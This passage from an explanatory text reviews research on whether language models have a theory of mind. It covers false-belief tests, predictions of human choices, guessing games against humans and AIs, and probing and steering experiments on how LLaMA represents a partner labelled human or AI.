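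The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave this story to GPT-3.5 and measured the probability it assigned to each continuation. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) gives the results. After a sentence in which Sam looks inside the bag, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 per cent. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" 99 per cent. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) says Kosinski later reported that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. He thought that either language models now had a theory of mind or the standard tests didn't measure it.

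Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave a wider set of tests to people and language models. Both scored close to 100 per cent on false-belief stories, including some the researchers wrote for the study. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining the Strange Stories. False-belief stories may be unusually easy for language models, though. On the benchmark *ToMBench* (2024), GPT-4 beat people on these stories but was about 11 points behind overall.

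GPT-4 did worse than people on only one of Strachan and colleagues' tests, which was recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, although Jill has only just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it seems to have had the information it needed when it answered the first question. LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people on the original question, but perhaps only because it tended to answer that a character didn't know. That would be response bias, as with the judges that called nearly every witness human.

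### Small changes to the stories

Ullman repeated Kosinski's test on GPT-3.5 after making small changes to the story. The table gives GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag.

| Change to the story | "Chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes her | 97% |
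| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Sam has no good reason to expect chocolate in any of the altered stories. A rule as short as Ruth's, "People believe the label", would give the model's answer in all five cases, and that answer happens to be right in the first.

GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake about a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. The model correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But it also gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark would think so, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

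Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the successes. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised some answers rather than learned to multiply with 99 per cent accuracy. This is a good argument, although GPT-3.5's answers were less consistent than they would have been if it were following a memorised rule. With the transparent bag, it still predicted that Sam, delighted with her find, loved eating popcorn. Ullman had at first reported "chocolate" here too, and later traced the difference to an extra space in the prompt.

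Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, pointed out that Kosinski had written only stories with false beliefs, so a model that always followed the label would pass every story about a mislabelled container. They added stories with accurate labels, along with more of Ullman's changes. The models did worse on the altered stories. They concluded that the models relied on shallow rules of thumb that work on the standard version.

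But a model can fail an altered story for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story about the transparent container one step at a time and found that models often missed the connection between seeing the container and knowing what is in it. In a test by Strachan and colleagues, 757 people also struggled with Ullman's kind of changes, failing on half of them. That doesn't mean those people lack a theory of mind, so failing an altered story can't settle whether a model has one.

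### How newer models do

By 2025, the leading models could write out reasoning before they answered, and they did much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used new stories written around seven kinds of change, because Ullman's stories were public and might have been in the models' training data. A Claude model got full marks for five of the seven kinds with reasoning switched on, and 70 per cent for the same five with it switched off.

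In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. The researchers take such cases as a sign that reasoning makes models more reliable at something they could already do, rather than giving them a new kind of understanding.

Every model failed on the remaining two kinds of change, apart from some partial credit for GPT-5. One kind used transparent containers, and the other put things on containers instead of in them. For instance, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see where it is. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. That looks like a standard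 answer to a familiar story. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the problem is hard for anything that can't picture the room. Both explanations could be right, since a model that can't picture the room would be more likely to fall back on the standard answer.

Some reasoning models also find false beliefs where there are none. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores from a benchmark that mixes stories about false beliefs with stories about true ones:

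| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

A program that treated every belief as false would score 100 per cent in the first column and zero in the second. o1-preview would have seemed perfect if tested only on false-belief stories, but its average score was less than nine points higher than GPT-4o's. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not apply to their successors.

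The critics would probably not accept even a perfect score on every version as proof of a theory of mind. In 2023, Ullman expected that later models might pass his altered stories, and he feared that developers would train on any published set of them. Like Block, he held that what produces a behaviour matters as well as the behaviour itself. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but not a recorded voice that does. So even if models passed, one could still reasonably deny that they had a theory of mind.

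Hu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to two different claims, that a model gives the answers people give and that it reaches them by the same computation. Their example is a robot with a single instruction, to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, which checks whether an animal with a dot on its forehead recognises its reflection, but it wouldn't recognise itself. They think that the high scores mostly support the first claim and that the failures count against the second. They are also wary of testing models with altered stories, which may measure general reasoning as well as theory of mind.

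A usable model of human minds, as defined earlier, has to contain information about beliefs that the language model uses, but it need not work by the same computation as a person's. Test scores alone can't establish that a language model has and uses this information, though they can make some shortcuts unlikely. For example, the rule about labels would explain GPT-3.5's answers to the stories about Sam, but not how Claude solved five kinds of altered story.

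### Predicting what people choose

The stories have correct answers because their writers decided what the characters saw and heard. Real behaviour is harder to predict, since people often don't do what would be sensible. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two gambles people would choose. The test used 9,831 problems from an existing collection, each answered by at least 15 people.

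Suppose the choice is between $5 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $12. The *expected value* of an option is

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …,

where x₁ is the first possible payment, p₁ is its probability, and so on. The gamble is worth 0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × $0 = $6 on average, so someone who always maximised expected value would take it. Many people would prefer the certain $5.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict people's choices. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that maximises expected value, but people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o therefore predicted that people would be much more rational than they were. Its predictions correlated with people's actual choices at 0.61. When it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

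GPT-4o's predictions still correlated with people's choices more strongly than a rule that simply picked the higher expected value, which would have a correlation of 0.48. Where its predictions departed from expected value, they must have tended to depart in the direction people do, but they didn't depart often enough. Reasoning first seems to have been part of why they stayed so close to expected value. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated with expected value at only 0.41 when it answered straight away and at 0.93 when it reasoned first. Their correlation with people's choices hardly changed, from 0.60 to 0.64.

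People also tend to assume that others are rational. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a task in which an observer sees what somebody chose and works out what that person likes. If a child takes one red sweet when she could have had a blue one and a green one together, she probably likes red a lot. If the red sweet was the only one on offer, taking it tells us much less. In the notation of probability,

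P(likes | choice) ∝ P(choice | likes) × P(likes),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The assumption of rationality is in P(choice | likes), because it sets how often people choose what they like best. Earlier research had found that people rank such choices almost exactly as this calculation does if it assumes fairly rational choosers. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 choices between sweets correlated with people's ranking at 0.97.

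So GPT-4o described people roughly as they describe each other, which isn't quite how they behave. By Watt's standard, this would count in its favour, but it could make a judge less accurate at telling humans from machines. The judge might take a real person's odd decision as a sign of a machine, or take a machine for a person because it always has a sensible reason for what it does. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices between the same gambles, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's predictions were more rational than an ordinary person's would have been.

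These models date from 2024, and some more recent experiments give similar results, though they measure the models' own choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99.2 per cent of the time when it was worth more than the certain amount and 2.6 per cent when it was worth less. In a large set of economic experiments, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. Neither result replicates Liu and colleagues' finding, because a model that always maximises expected value in its own choices might still predict correctly that people won't.

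A model doesn't need much of an idea of a person to make good predictions of this kind, either. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a language model trained on arithmetic whose internal numbers helped predict human choices. Presumably this works because predicting who will take a gamble depends largely on calculating what the gamble is worth.

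### Playing against humans and against AIs

If a language model has different expectations of people and machines, it should play differently against them. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and if they have worked that out too, it is 15. After k such steps, the guess is

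50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which gets ever closer to zero. Perfectly rational players who knew that everyone else was perfectly rational would all guess 0.

Kim had 28 models play the game 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent. A sentence in the prompt described the opponents, who weren't real, as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you". The guesses of 21 models clearly depended on this description. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI.

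According to Kim, people in experiments most often guess between about 22 and 33. The aim is to come close to two thirds of the average guess, so 20 would be exactly right if people averaged 30. A few very high guesses could raise the average and make 20 too low. Still, 20 is a reasonable guess, and it isn't based on the assumption that people are perfectly rational.

This seems to conflict with the predictions about gambles, which were far too rational. Many of Kim's models are newer, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers have also studied this game for three decades, so a model's training data could include what people usually guess, and the model could have worked from that figure without reasoning about the players. It would have no such figure for thousands of unfamiliar gambles.

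The guesses against AIs were less accurate. If the 28 models had played one another, the averages in Kim's results imply a mean guess of about 8.6, so the winning number would have been about 5.8. The 13 models that usually guessed 0 against other AIs therefore overestimated how well their opponents would play. Older models guessed even higher. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played the game against ChatGPT and Claude, which had both picked 50. The belief that an AI will play perfectly seems to come more from what people write about AIs than from knowledge of how language models play, as the label-association explanation would predict.

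Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, partly because most models guessed slightly lower on average against AIs described as "like you" than against other AIs. But the prompt told the models who their opponents were, and associating "AI" with "rational" would be enough to lower their guesses. Adding "like you" might strengthen that association. Kim acknowledges that the wording of the prompts may have affected the results.

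### From people in general to one witness

Nearly all of these predictions concern people in general. For each gamble, Liu and colleagues knew only how often people had chosen each option. If 60 per cent of a group take one gamble and 60 per cent take another, a model could predict both figures exactly without predicting whether the same people took both. In the guessing game, a player needs to estimate only the group's average guess. The false-belief test is about a named person, but anyone who read the label Sam read would believe the same thing.

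A judge has to decide about one witness. Omar starts from what he knows about memory in general, then uses the cold hands and the brother's graduation to work out what this witness probably confused. A language model that did the same should predict the witness's next answer better than it could from knowing only how most people answer. It should also sometimes be wrong about this witness in particular, as the third condition for a usable model requires. The results on gambles and guessing games don't show whether a model can do this.

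A model may also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini did poorly at choosing an action that fitted what somebody meant in a simulated situation. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could keep track of people's beliefs but had trouble deciding what to do about them. GPT-4 gave a definite answer about Lisa and the curtains only when it was asked a different question. A model judging a transcript gets no such help, because nobody tells it to consider the witness's memory.

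To find out whether models use their knowledge of people when they decide who is human, researchers would need to measure both abilities in the same models. Zhao and colleagues came close by having GPT-5 both explain the Strange Stories and judge who had written the explanations. But they kept only correct explanations, so their results can't show whether models that explain people better are also better at judging who wrote an explanation. Kim told the models who was human instead of asking them to work it out.

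Results from separate experiments allow a rough comparison. In the table, the guesses are the medians Kim reports. The last column gives accuracy on the pairs from Inverse Turing Bench, which Hager and colleagues measured for every entry except GPT-5, where the figure comes from Hasan and colleagues.

| Model | Guess against humans | Guess against AIs | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 64.8% |
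| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 | 14.9 | 1 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 0 | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 39.9% |

GPT-3.5 played the same way against everyone and was bad at identifying the human. GPT-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 played very differently against humans and AIs, but did no better than chance at picking out the human from two transcripts. GPT-4 had also matched or beaten people on most of the tests that Strachan and colleagues gave it. Perhaps these two models didn't apply what they knew about people to the transcripts, or perhaps knowing that people are less rational than AIs is little help in judging messages like "hbu". The teams may have used different versions and settings of the same models, and five models are too few to show whether the two abilities usually go together. But the results for GPT-4 and Haiku suggest that a model can expect humans and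 AIs to behave differently and still be unable to tell them apart.

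## What changes when a model is told its partner is human or AI

Kim told language models whether their opponents were humans or AIs, and most of the models changed how they played. Rachel Metzgar, a doctoral student at Princeton University, has run similar experiments with conversations. She has two copies of a language model talk to each other, and in a line of one copy's instructions, she tells it that its partner is a human or an AI. The partner is the same model in both cases, so any difference in how the first copy talks must come from that line.

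The first study, *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners*, used GPT-3.5-turbo to simulate 50 participants, who held 2,000 conversations. The simulated participants were more polite with partners labelled "human" and used more interpersonal discourse markers (phrases such as "you know" that keep the listener involved), in addition to the extra questions and mental-state words mentioned earlier. They wrote more and sounded more positive with partners labelled "AI".

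*Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of talk slides by Metzgar, describes a second study that also looks inside the model. It used LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The slides mark several analyses as "in progress" and list tests of other language models as future work. The results are early and cover only one old model, so they may not hold for current ones.

### The same partner under two labels

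This study also had 2,000 conversations, with 50 simulated participants discussing 40 topics for five turns each. The instructions included "You believe you are speaking to Gregory (a human)", or named the partner as Rebecca (a human), ChatGPT (an AI) or GPT-4 (an AI). Metzgar then ran a control set of 2,000 conversations in which the instructions didn't mention a partner's identity but included "Your code word for this session is", followed by "a human" or "an AI".

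Of 23 measures, 17 differed between the two labels, and none differed between the two code words. The code words were a control, since a language model's output can shift with almost any word in its instructions. The words "a human" had no detectable effect as a code word, so LLaMA must have responded to what the other sentence said about its partner. This is evidence against the simplest kind of label association, in which the word "human" anywhere in the instructions produces human-sounding text. LLaMA could still have learned how conversations with people usually read and written in that style.

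However, the control included no names, so "Gregory" or "GPT-4" might have had the same effect without a label. Describing a partner as "Gregory (an AI)" would help to separate the effect of the name from that of the label. In Kim's game, the prompts named nobody and only swapped "humans" and "other AI models". A label can therefore change a model's behaviour without a name, at least when the behaviour is choosing a number.

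Metzgar also ran a parallel experiment with 23 people, who each had 40 spoken conversations in a brain scanner. Metzgar's earlier talk, *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds?*, describes the design. Each conversation lasted two and a half minutes, with a partner introduced as Sam or Casey, both supposedly human, or as ChatGPT or Gemini. All four were the same language model, with the same instructions to pretend to be human. The table shows whether each measure was higher with the human label or the AI label.

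| Measure | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human | Human | AI, on social topics |
| Language about mental states | Human | Human | AI, on social topics |
| "Like" as a discourse marker | Human | Human | Human |
| Interpersonal markers | Human | Human | No difference |
| Number of words | AI | No difference | Human, on nonsocial topics |
| Politeness | Human | AI | No difference |
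| Positive sentiment | AI | AI | No difference |
| Rated quality of the conversation | – | AI | Human |
| Rated connectedness | – | Human | Human |

LLaMA and the people agree on only two of these measures, "like" and connectedness, and show opposite effects on three. The slides report four label effects in people, although their table marks six, three of them only for some topics. LLaMA's larger number of effects doesn't mean much, because 23 people differ from each other far more than 50 copies of one model do, which makes small effects harder to detect in people. The opposite effects are more informative, because they suggest that LLaMA hasn't simply learned how people behave when they talk to machines. This is unsurprising, since most of what people had written about talking to AIs by 2023 was presumably fiction and commentary.

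This isn't evidence for or against a usable model of human minds, because knowing what a partner is like doesn't determine how to treat it. Two people who both know that a chatbot has no feelings may still disagree about whether to thank it.

The kinds of measure that changed are more relevant. The mind-model explanation in the opening table allows for a change only where the label bears on what the partner can know, feel or do. Asking a human more questions fits this, since a human has a life to ask about. But eight of LLaMA's 17 effects concern discourse markers, filler words and "like", which have no obvious connection to the partner's mind. LLaMA also expressed uncertainty with more adverbs when told its partner was human and more nouns and adjectives when told it was an AI, a little like the difference between "maybe" and "there is a possibility". Together these changes look like the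 difference between chatting and writing. A model that had only learned how chats read would produce them. So might a model that represented the partner's mind, since people chat to get on with each other, which only makes sense with a partner who can feel something.

The 17 effects also aren't independent of one another. Two are totals that include others on the list, and the rest may have spread from a few early differences. If LLaMA asks Gregory about his weekend, the partner will describe a weekend, and LLaMA's next message will probably be chattier too. The partner is the same model under both labels, but its replies can differ. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in experiments with 492 people by preparing the partners' replies in advance. The AI's replies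 created more closeness than the human ones, but only when they were labelled as human.

Participants in Metzgar's experiment also noticed differences that the partners' instructions can't explain. One of the first 15 said they could "almost feel where they would take a pause to think" with the humans, while the chatbots seemed scripted. Another found it strange that chatbots talked about their own experiences. All 15 said that current chatbots have no mind.

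### Reading the label from the activations

Metzgar next tested whether LLaMA's activations carry information about the partner's label. For this she used probes, following a method from 2024 described below. LLaMA computes 41 lists of numbers for each token, one after another, and each list contains 5,120 numbers. The procedure for one of them goes like this:

1. Run the 2,000 conversations and save the list for the token at which LLaMA is about to reply.
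2. Using 80 per cent of the conversations, let a computer find the weights that best separate "human" from "AI" in

p(human) = σ(w·h + b).

3. Test the result on the other 20 per cent.

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of 5,120 weights. The dot product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability.

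The best of the 41 probes classified 79.5 per cent of the test conversations correctly. The best probe for the code words reached 55.0 per cent, no better than the best of 41 would do by chance. Averaged over all the lists, the figures were 73.6 and 51.7 per cent.

So the activations do contain information that correlates with the partner's label, but it may not be information about the partner. By the time Metzgar reads them, LLaMA has been writing differently for several turns, so a probe could be detecting the "likes" and the questions already in the conversation, much as Ruth gets her answer from the spelling.

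A rough calculation shows how little the text would need to differ. Under the signal detection assumptions used earlier, an unbiased judge with sensitivity d′ is right with probability Φ(d′/2), so 79.5 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 1.65. Suppose that one feature of the text, such as the number of questions, differs between the two labels by 0.6 standard deviations. Alone it would give an accuracy of only 62 per cent. But independent features combine as

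d′ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²),

so eight of that size would give a d′ of 1.70 and an accuracy of 80 per cent. The 0.6 is invented and real features overlap, but a probe that read only the text could plausibly do this well.

The code-word control can't show which account is right. The code words didn't measurably change how LLaMA wrote, so a probe that relied on changes in the text would also have failed on the control conversations. Under either account, the probe would score near 80 per cent for the labels and near 50 for the code words. The control does rule out that the probe was detecting the words "a human" in the instructions, since both sets of instructions contained them.

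The label probes' results also hint that the text played some part. The probes beat chance on all 41 lists, one more than LLaMA's 40 layers. In a later analysis, Metzgar counts the extra list as the one from before the first layer, where the numbers reflect a single token and none of the text around it. If she counted the same way here, a probe could beat chance on that list only if the token itself tended to differ between the two labels.

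One way to avoid the problem would be to take the reading before LLaMA writes its first word. The conversations would then differ only in their instructions, for both the labels and the code words.

### Earlier probes for age, gender and education

The method comes from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Chen, Wu and colleagues used the same LLaMA model and wanted to show chatbot users what it had inferred about them. To train the probes, they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA invent thousands of conversations between an assistant and a user of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, to each conversation and read the activations at the end. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

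Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the late ones, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But the last token's list gathers information from earlier tokens layer by layer, and information about their wording would build up in the same way.

Two years later, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the same conversations without a language model. He gave a simple classifier the counts of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters in each conversation, weighted by TF-IDF.

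| User's trait | Guessing the commonest answer | Probe | Word and letter counts | Counts, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMA's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

The counts did as well as the probes, even when Garg used only the user's side of the conversation. They did worse in the last column, so their accuracy had depended partly on how GPT-3.5 writes and partly on how it portrays a teenager or a rich man. Garg doesn't conclude that LLaMA lacks a model of its user. The conversations had been written to reveal the trait, so almost any method would have found it, and the probes' accuracy can't show whether LLaMA represents the user.

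Metzgar's labels appear only in the instructions, so her probes have less obvious text to go on. Comparing the probes with word counts from the transcripts is therefore more worthwhile for her conversations than for Chen and colleagues'. If predictions from word counts were 79 per cent accurate, we would learn nothing about the partner from the probe's score, but if they were 60 per cent accurate, the activations would have to contain something more than the word counts.

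### Steering the model towards "human" or "AI"

To test whether LLaMA uses the information that the probes found, Metzgar changed its activations while it was answering 60 everyday questions and checked whether its answers changed. The change is

h′ = h + N·y·w,

where h is the list of activations for the last token and w is the probe's list of weights. The number y is +1 to push towards "human" and −1 to push towards "AI", and N sets the strength of the push.

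A made-up example with two numbers instead of 5,120 shows why this works. Let h = (2, 1), w = (0.6, −0.8) and b = 0. Then w·h + b = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the probe gives a 60 per cent probability that the partner is human. Adding 4w to h gives (4.4, −2.2), which raises the total to 4.4 and the probability to 99 per cent. Subtracting 4w from h gives (−0.4, 4.2), which lowers the total to −3.6 and the probability to 3 per cent. The push moves the activations in the direction that changes the probe's output most. The experiment tests whether the same direction also affects LLaMA.

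Metzgar steered the model at the 15 layers with the most accurate probes. She tried six strengths from 1 to 8 and chose 4 because it changed a good number of measures without making the text too repetitive. At that strength, 13 of 21 measures differed between answers steered towards "human" and towards "AI". Choosing a strength partly by how many measures it changes tends to inflate the count, unless the count is repeated on new questions.

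Steering produced changes similar to those the label produced. The label changed 15 of the 21 measures, and steering moved 11 of those 15 in the same direction, including the measures of questions, discourse markers, "like" and language about mental states. Steering didn't reproduce the differences in politeness and sentiment.

One of the 60 questions asks how to get a neighbour to be quieter without being rude. Without steering, LLaMA gives a numbered list of tips. When it is steered towards "human", its answer includes a remark that we've all been there, and stage directions such as "*giggle*", "*blush*" and "*nod*" are scattered through the advice. When it is steered towards "AI", it gives a numbered list that is shorter and more businesslike than the unsteered one.

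The giggling answer is very different in manner, but it isn't obviously better suited to a human reader. In the answer steered towards "AI", LLaMA drafts a message for the person asking to send to the neighbour, saying that less noise would "greatly improve my sleep". If steering had made LLaMA represent its partner as an AI, the message shouldn't mention the partner's sleep. This is a single example, and the question more or less implies that a human is asking. But checking what the other 59 answers assume about the reader would be easy, and it would be a better test of a model of minds than counting "likes".

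Steering doesn't solve the problem of changed text either. If the probe had found a direction that represents "this conversation has been chatty so far", pushing along it would also produce chatty answers, with filler words and questions, because a language model tends to continue in the style of what came before. The experiment gives evidence that the direction affects how LLaMA writes, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents.

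Another possibility is that Metzgar's push towards "human" moved LLaMA out of its own usual role, without giving it any information about its partner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a language model's default manner, that of a helpful assistant, corresponds roughly to a direction in its activations, and that prompts and some ordinary conversations can move the model away from it. Numbered tips are more typical of an assistant than giggling is. One could check this explanation by measuring the angle between Metzgar's direction and the assistant direction.

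A random push might also change some of the measures, and the results Metzgar presents don't include one for comparison. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, when they steered newer models' answers to questions about the user. Random directions changed 13 per cent of the answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 27 per cent in Qwen3-8B. An ordinary steering direction, calculated from Llama's activations much as one would be for a partner's label, changed only 21 per cent. A random push is unlikely to reproduce 11 of the label's effects in the right direction, but it would be good to know how many it does reproduce.

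### Comparing the probe with mental concepts

Metzgar also tried to find out what the probe's direction stands for. She wrote 40 prompts about humans and 40 about AIs for each of ten mental concepts, among them emotion, attention, agency and social cognition. One emotion prompt describes a human who takes a deep breath to calm down, and its counterpart describes an AI that runs a scheduled cooldown routine. The contrast between LLaMA's activations for the two sets gives a direction, c, for that concept. Its *cosine similarity* with the probe's weights is

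cos(c, w) = c·w / (|c| |w|),

where |c| and |w| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the probe had picked up a distinction between human and machine attention, for instance, its weights should point partly along the attention direction.

She made five more directions for comparison:

- *Biology.* A human's cells divide to repair a wound, while an AI's subroutines replicate to repair a corrupted module.
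- *Shapes.* These prompts contrast a round pebble with a jagged crystal, and mention neither humans nor AIs.
- *Formality, expertise and helpfulness.* Here the contrast is between, say, somebody who sends three short messages in a row and somebody who writes one long one.

All ten mental concepts aligned with the probe more closely than biology or shapes did, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Attention, social cognition and thinking aligned especially closely. Formality and helpfulness did not differ reliably from shapes, and expertise did not differ reliably from biology. Metzgar concludes that the partner's label seems to involve information about minds in particular.

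The biology prompts mention humans and AIs as often as the mental prompts do, and contrast everyday words with technical ones in the same way, so those features alone can't explain the closer match with the mental concepts. A quirk of the calculation that makes any two directions look similar can't explain it either, since that should have affected the shapes too.

But the text might still explain the closer match. LLaMA used more language about mental states with partners labelled human, so a probe that relied on the text would partly be detecting that language. Its direction should then resemble the directions for attention and emotion more than the direction for dividing cells, which rarely come up in small talk. The label-association explanation predicts the same result, because people write about humans as thinking and feeling far more often than as collections of cells.

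The formality comparison doesn't rule out that the probe is just detecting a casual style, because its prompts describe casual messages without being casual themselves. "Think about someone sending three short messages in a row" is a formal sentence, and the activations for reading it need not resemble those for a chat full of "like" and "you know". A fairer test would take the direction from the same replies written casually and formally, as the two versions of the January transcript would be.

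The mental prompts contrast humans with AIs, while the formality prompts mostly mention neither. So when a mental concept lines up better than formality, the cause could be either the mental content or the mention of humans and AIs. Only the comparison with biology holds that mention constant.

Significance also doesn't show how close the match is. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√5,120, or 0.014, so a cosine of 0.1 would be well above chance even though the directions would be 84 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. Even a close match wouldn't show that the model uses the concept directions. Metzgar has begun steering LLaMA with them, and her answer so far to whether they change its behaviour meaningfully is "Maybe!"

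In her own slides, she raises the main doubt, which is whether language models have something like a human theory of mind or have only learned that text about humans tends to contain more questions than text about AI. Either could be true given the evidence so far.

### Traits that nobody states

Some of these doubts are easier to answer for the user's traits. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class and mentioned somebody who differed from them, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They then tested the probes on prompts in which users gave only a name, a job or a hobby. A probe that had only learned to detect the word "woman" would fail on this test, because a user might say only that her name is Molly.

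Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained separate probes for each of four newer models, and in each model the probes trained on stated traits also worked well on names, jobs and hobbies. In Magistral, a French model, the AUC for telling men's first names from women's was 0.989. In Qwen3, the probe's gender scores for users' jobs had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. The probes also distinguished users' wealth from their neighbours', so they weren't just responding to any mention of wealth.

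These findings make the names in Metzgar's experiment look more important. Unlike "GPT-4", "Gregory" and "Rebecca" suggest a gender and perhaps a background, so a probe that separates the human names from the AI names might partly be detecting whether the partner has a gender.

The traits also come closer than the partner's label to meeting the conditions for a usable model of human minds. The activations carry the information, and changing them changes the models' guesses about where the user's parents come from or whether the user is called Luna or Max. The information can also be wrong about a particular person, such as a man who works as a nanny, and the output can then be wrong in the same way. Chen and colleagues saw such an error affect the content of an answer, not just its style, when they steered LLaMA towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status. Asked about travel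 to Hawaii, it said there were no direct flights, although it had suggested some before.

These inferences come from stereotypes, though. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could search the text used to train one of their models, OLMo. The gender that OLMo inferred from a job correlated at 0.80 with how often that text showed women doing the job. So a language model can learn an association from text, attach it to the right person and use it in several tasks, which means that relying on label associations doesn't always rule out having a usable representation of a person. But gender and income aren't beliefs, wishes or feelings, so these findings don't show that the model represents a person's mind.

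Holmov and colleagues found a limit to this kind of transfer when they turned from short invented prompts to real conversations. They first asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, covering 13 traits such as education and trust in AI. They treated its answers as its beliefs, whether or not they were true. Next they trained a compressor to reduce the activations for the conversation to 128 numbers, v = Ah. They added these to a second copy of the model that hadn't read the conversation,

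h′ = h + Bv,

and adjusted A and B until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. Whatever the second copy "knew" about the user must have come through those 128 numbers. Steering with them changed 78 per cent of Llama's answers about the chosen trait, though it also changed 37 per cent of its answers about the others.

For comparison, they trained ordinary probes on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at a user's trait. Averaged over the possible answers, the probes' F1 was 0.98 or 0.99 on such prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations, where they had to match the model's own answers about the user. A direction that works when the text makes a trait obvious may therefore miss much of what the model infers from less explicit text.

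Metzgar's probe could have the same weakness, because LLaMA was always told whether its partner was a human or an AI, and a judge in an inverted Turing test is not. Running the probe on transcripts that don't identify the partner, such as those in Inverse Turing Bench, would show whether the direction associated with being told "a human" is also associated with deciding that a witness is human.

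## How models represent beliefs and kinds of mind

Metzgar used probes to look for one distinction, between a human partner and an AI. Other researchers have looked for more specific mental content. Some ask whether a language model keeps track of what each character in a story believes. Others ask whether models sort humans, animals and machines the way people tend to, by what each can feel and do.

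### Reading a character's belief

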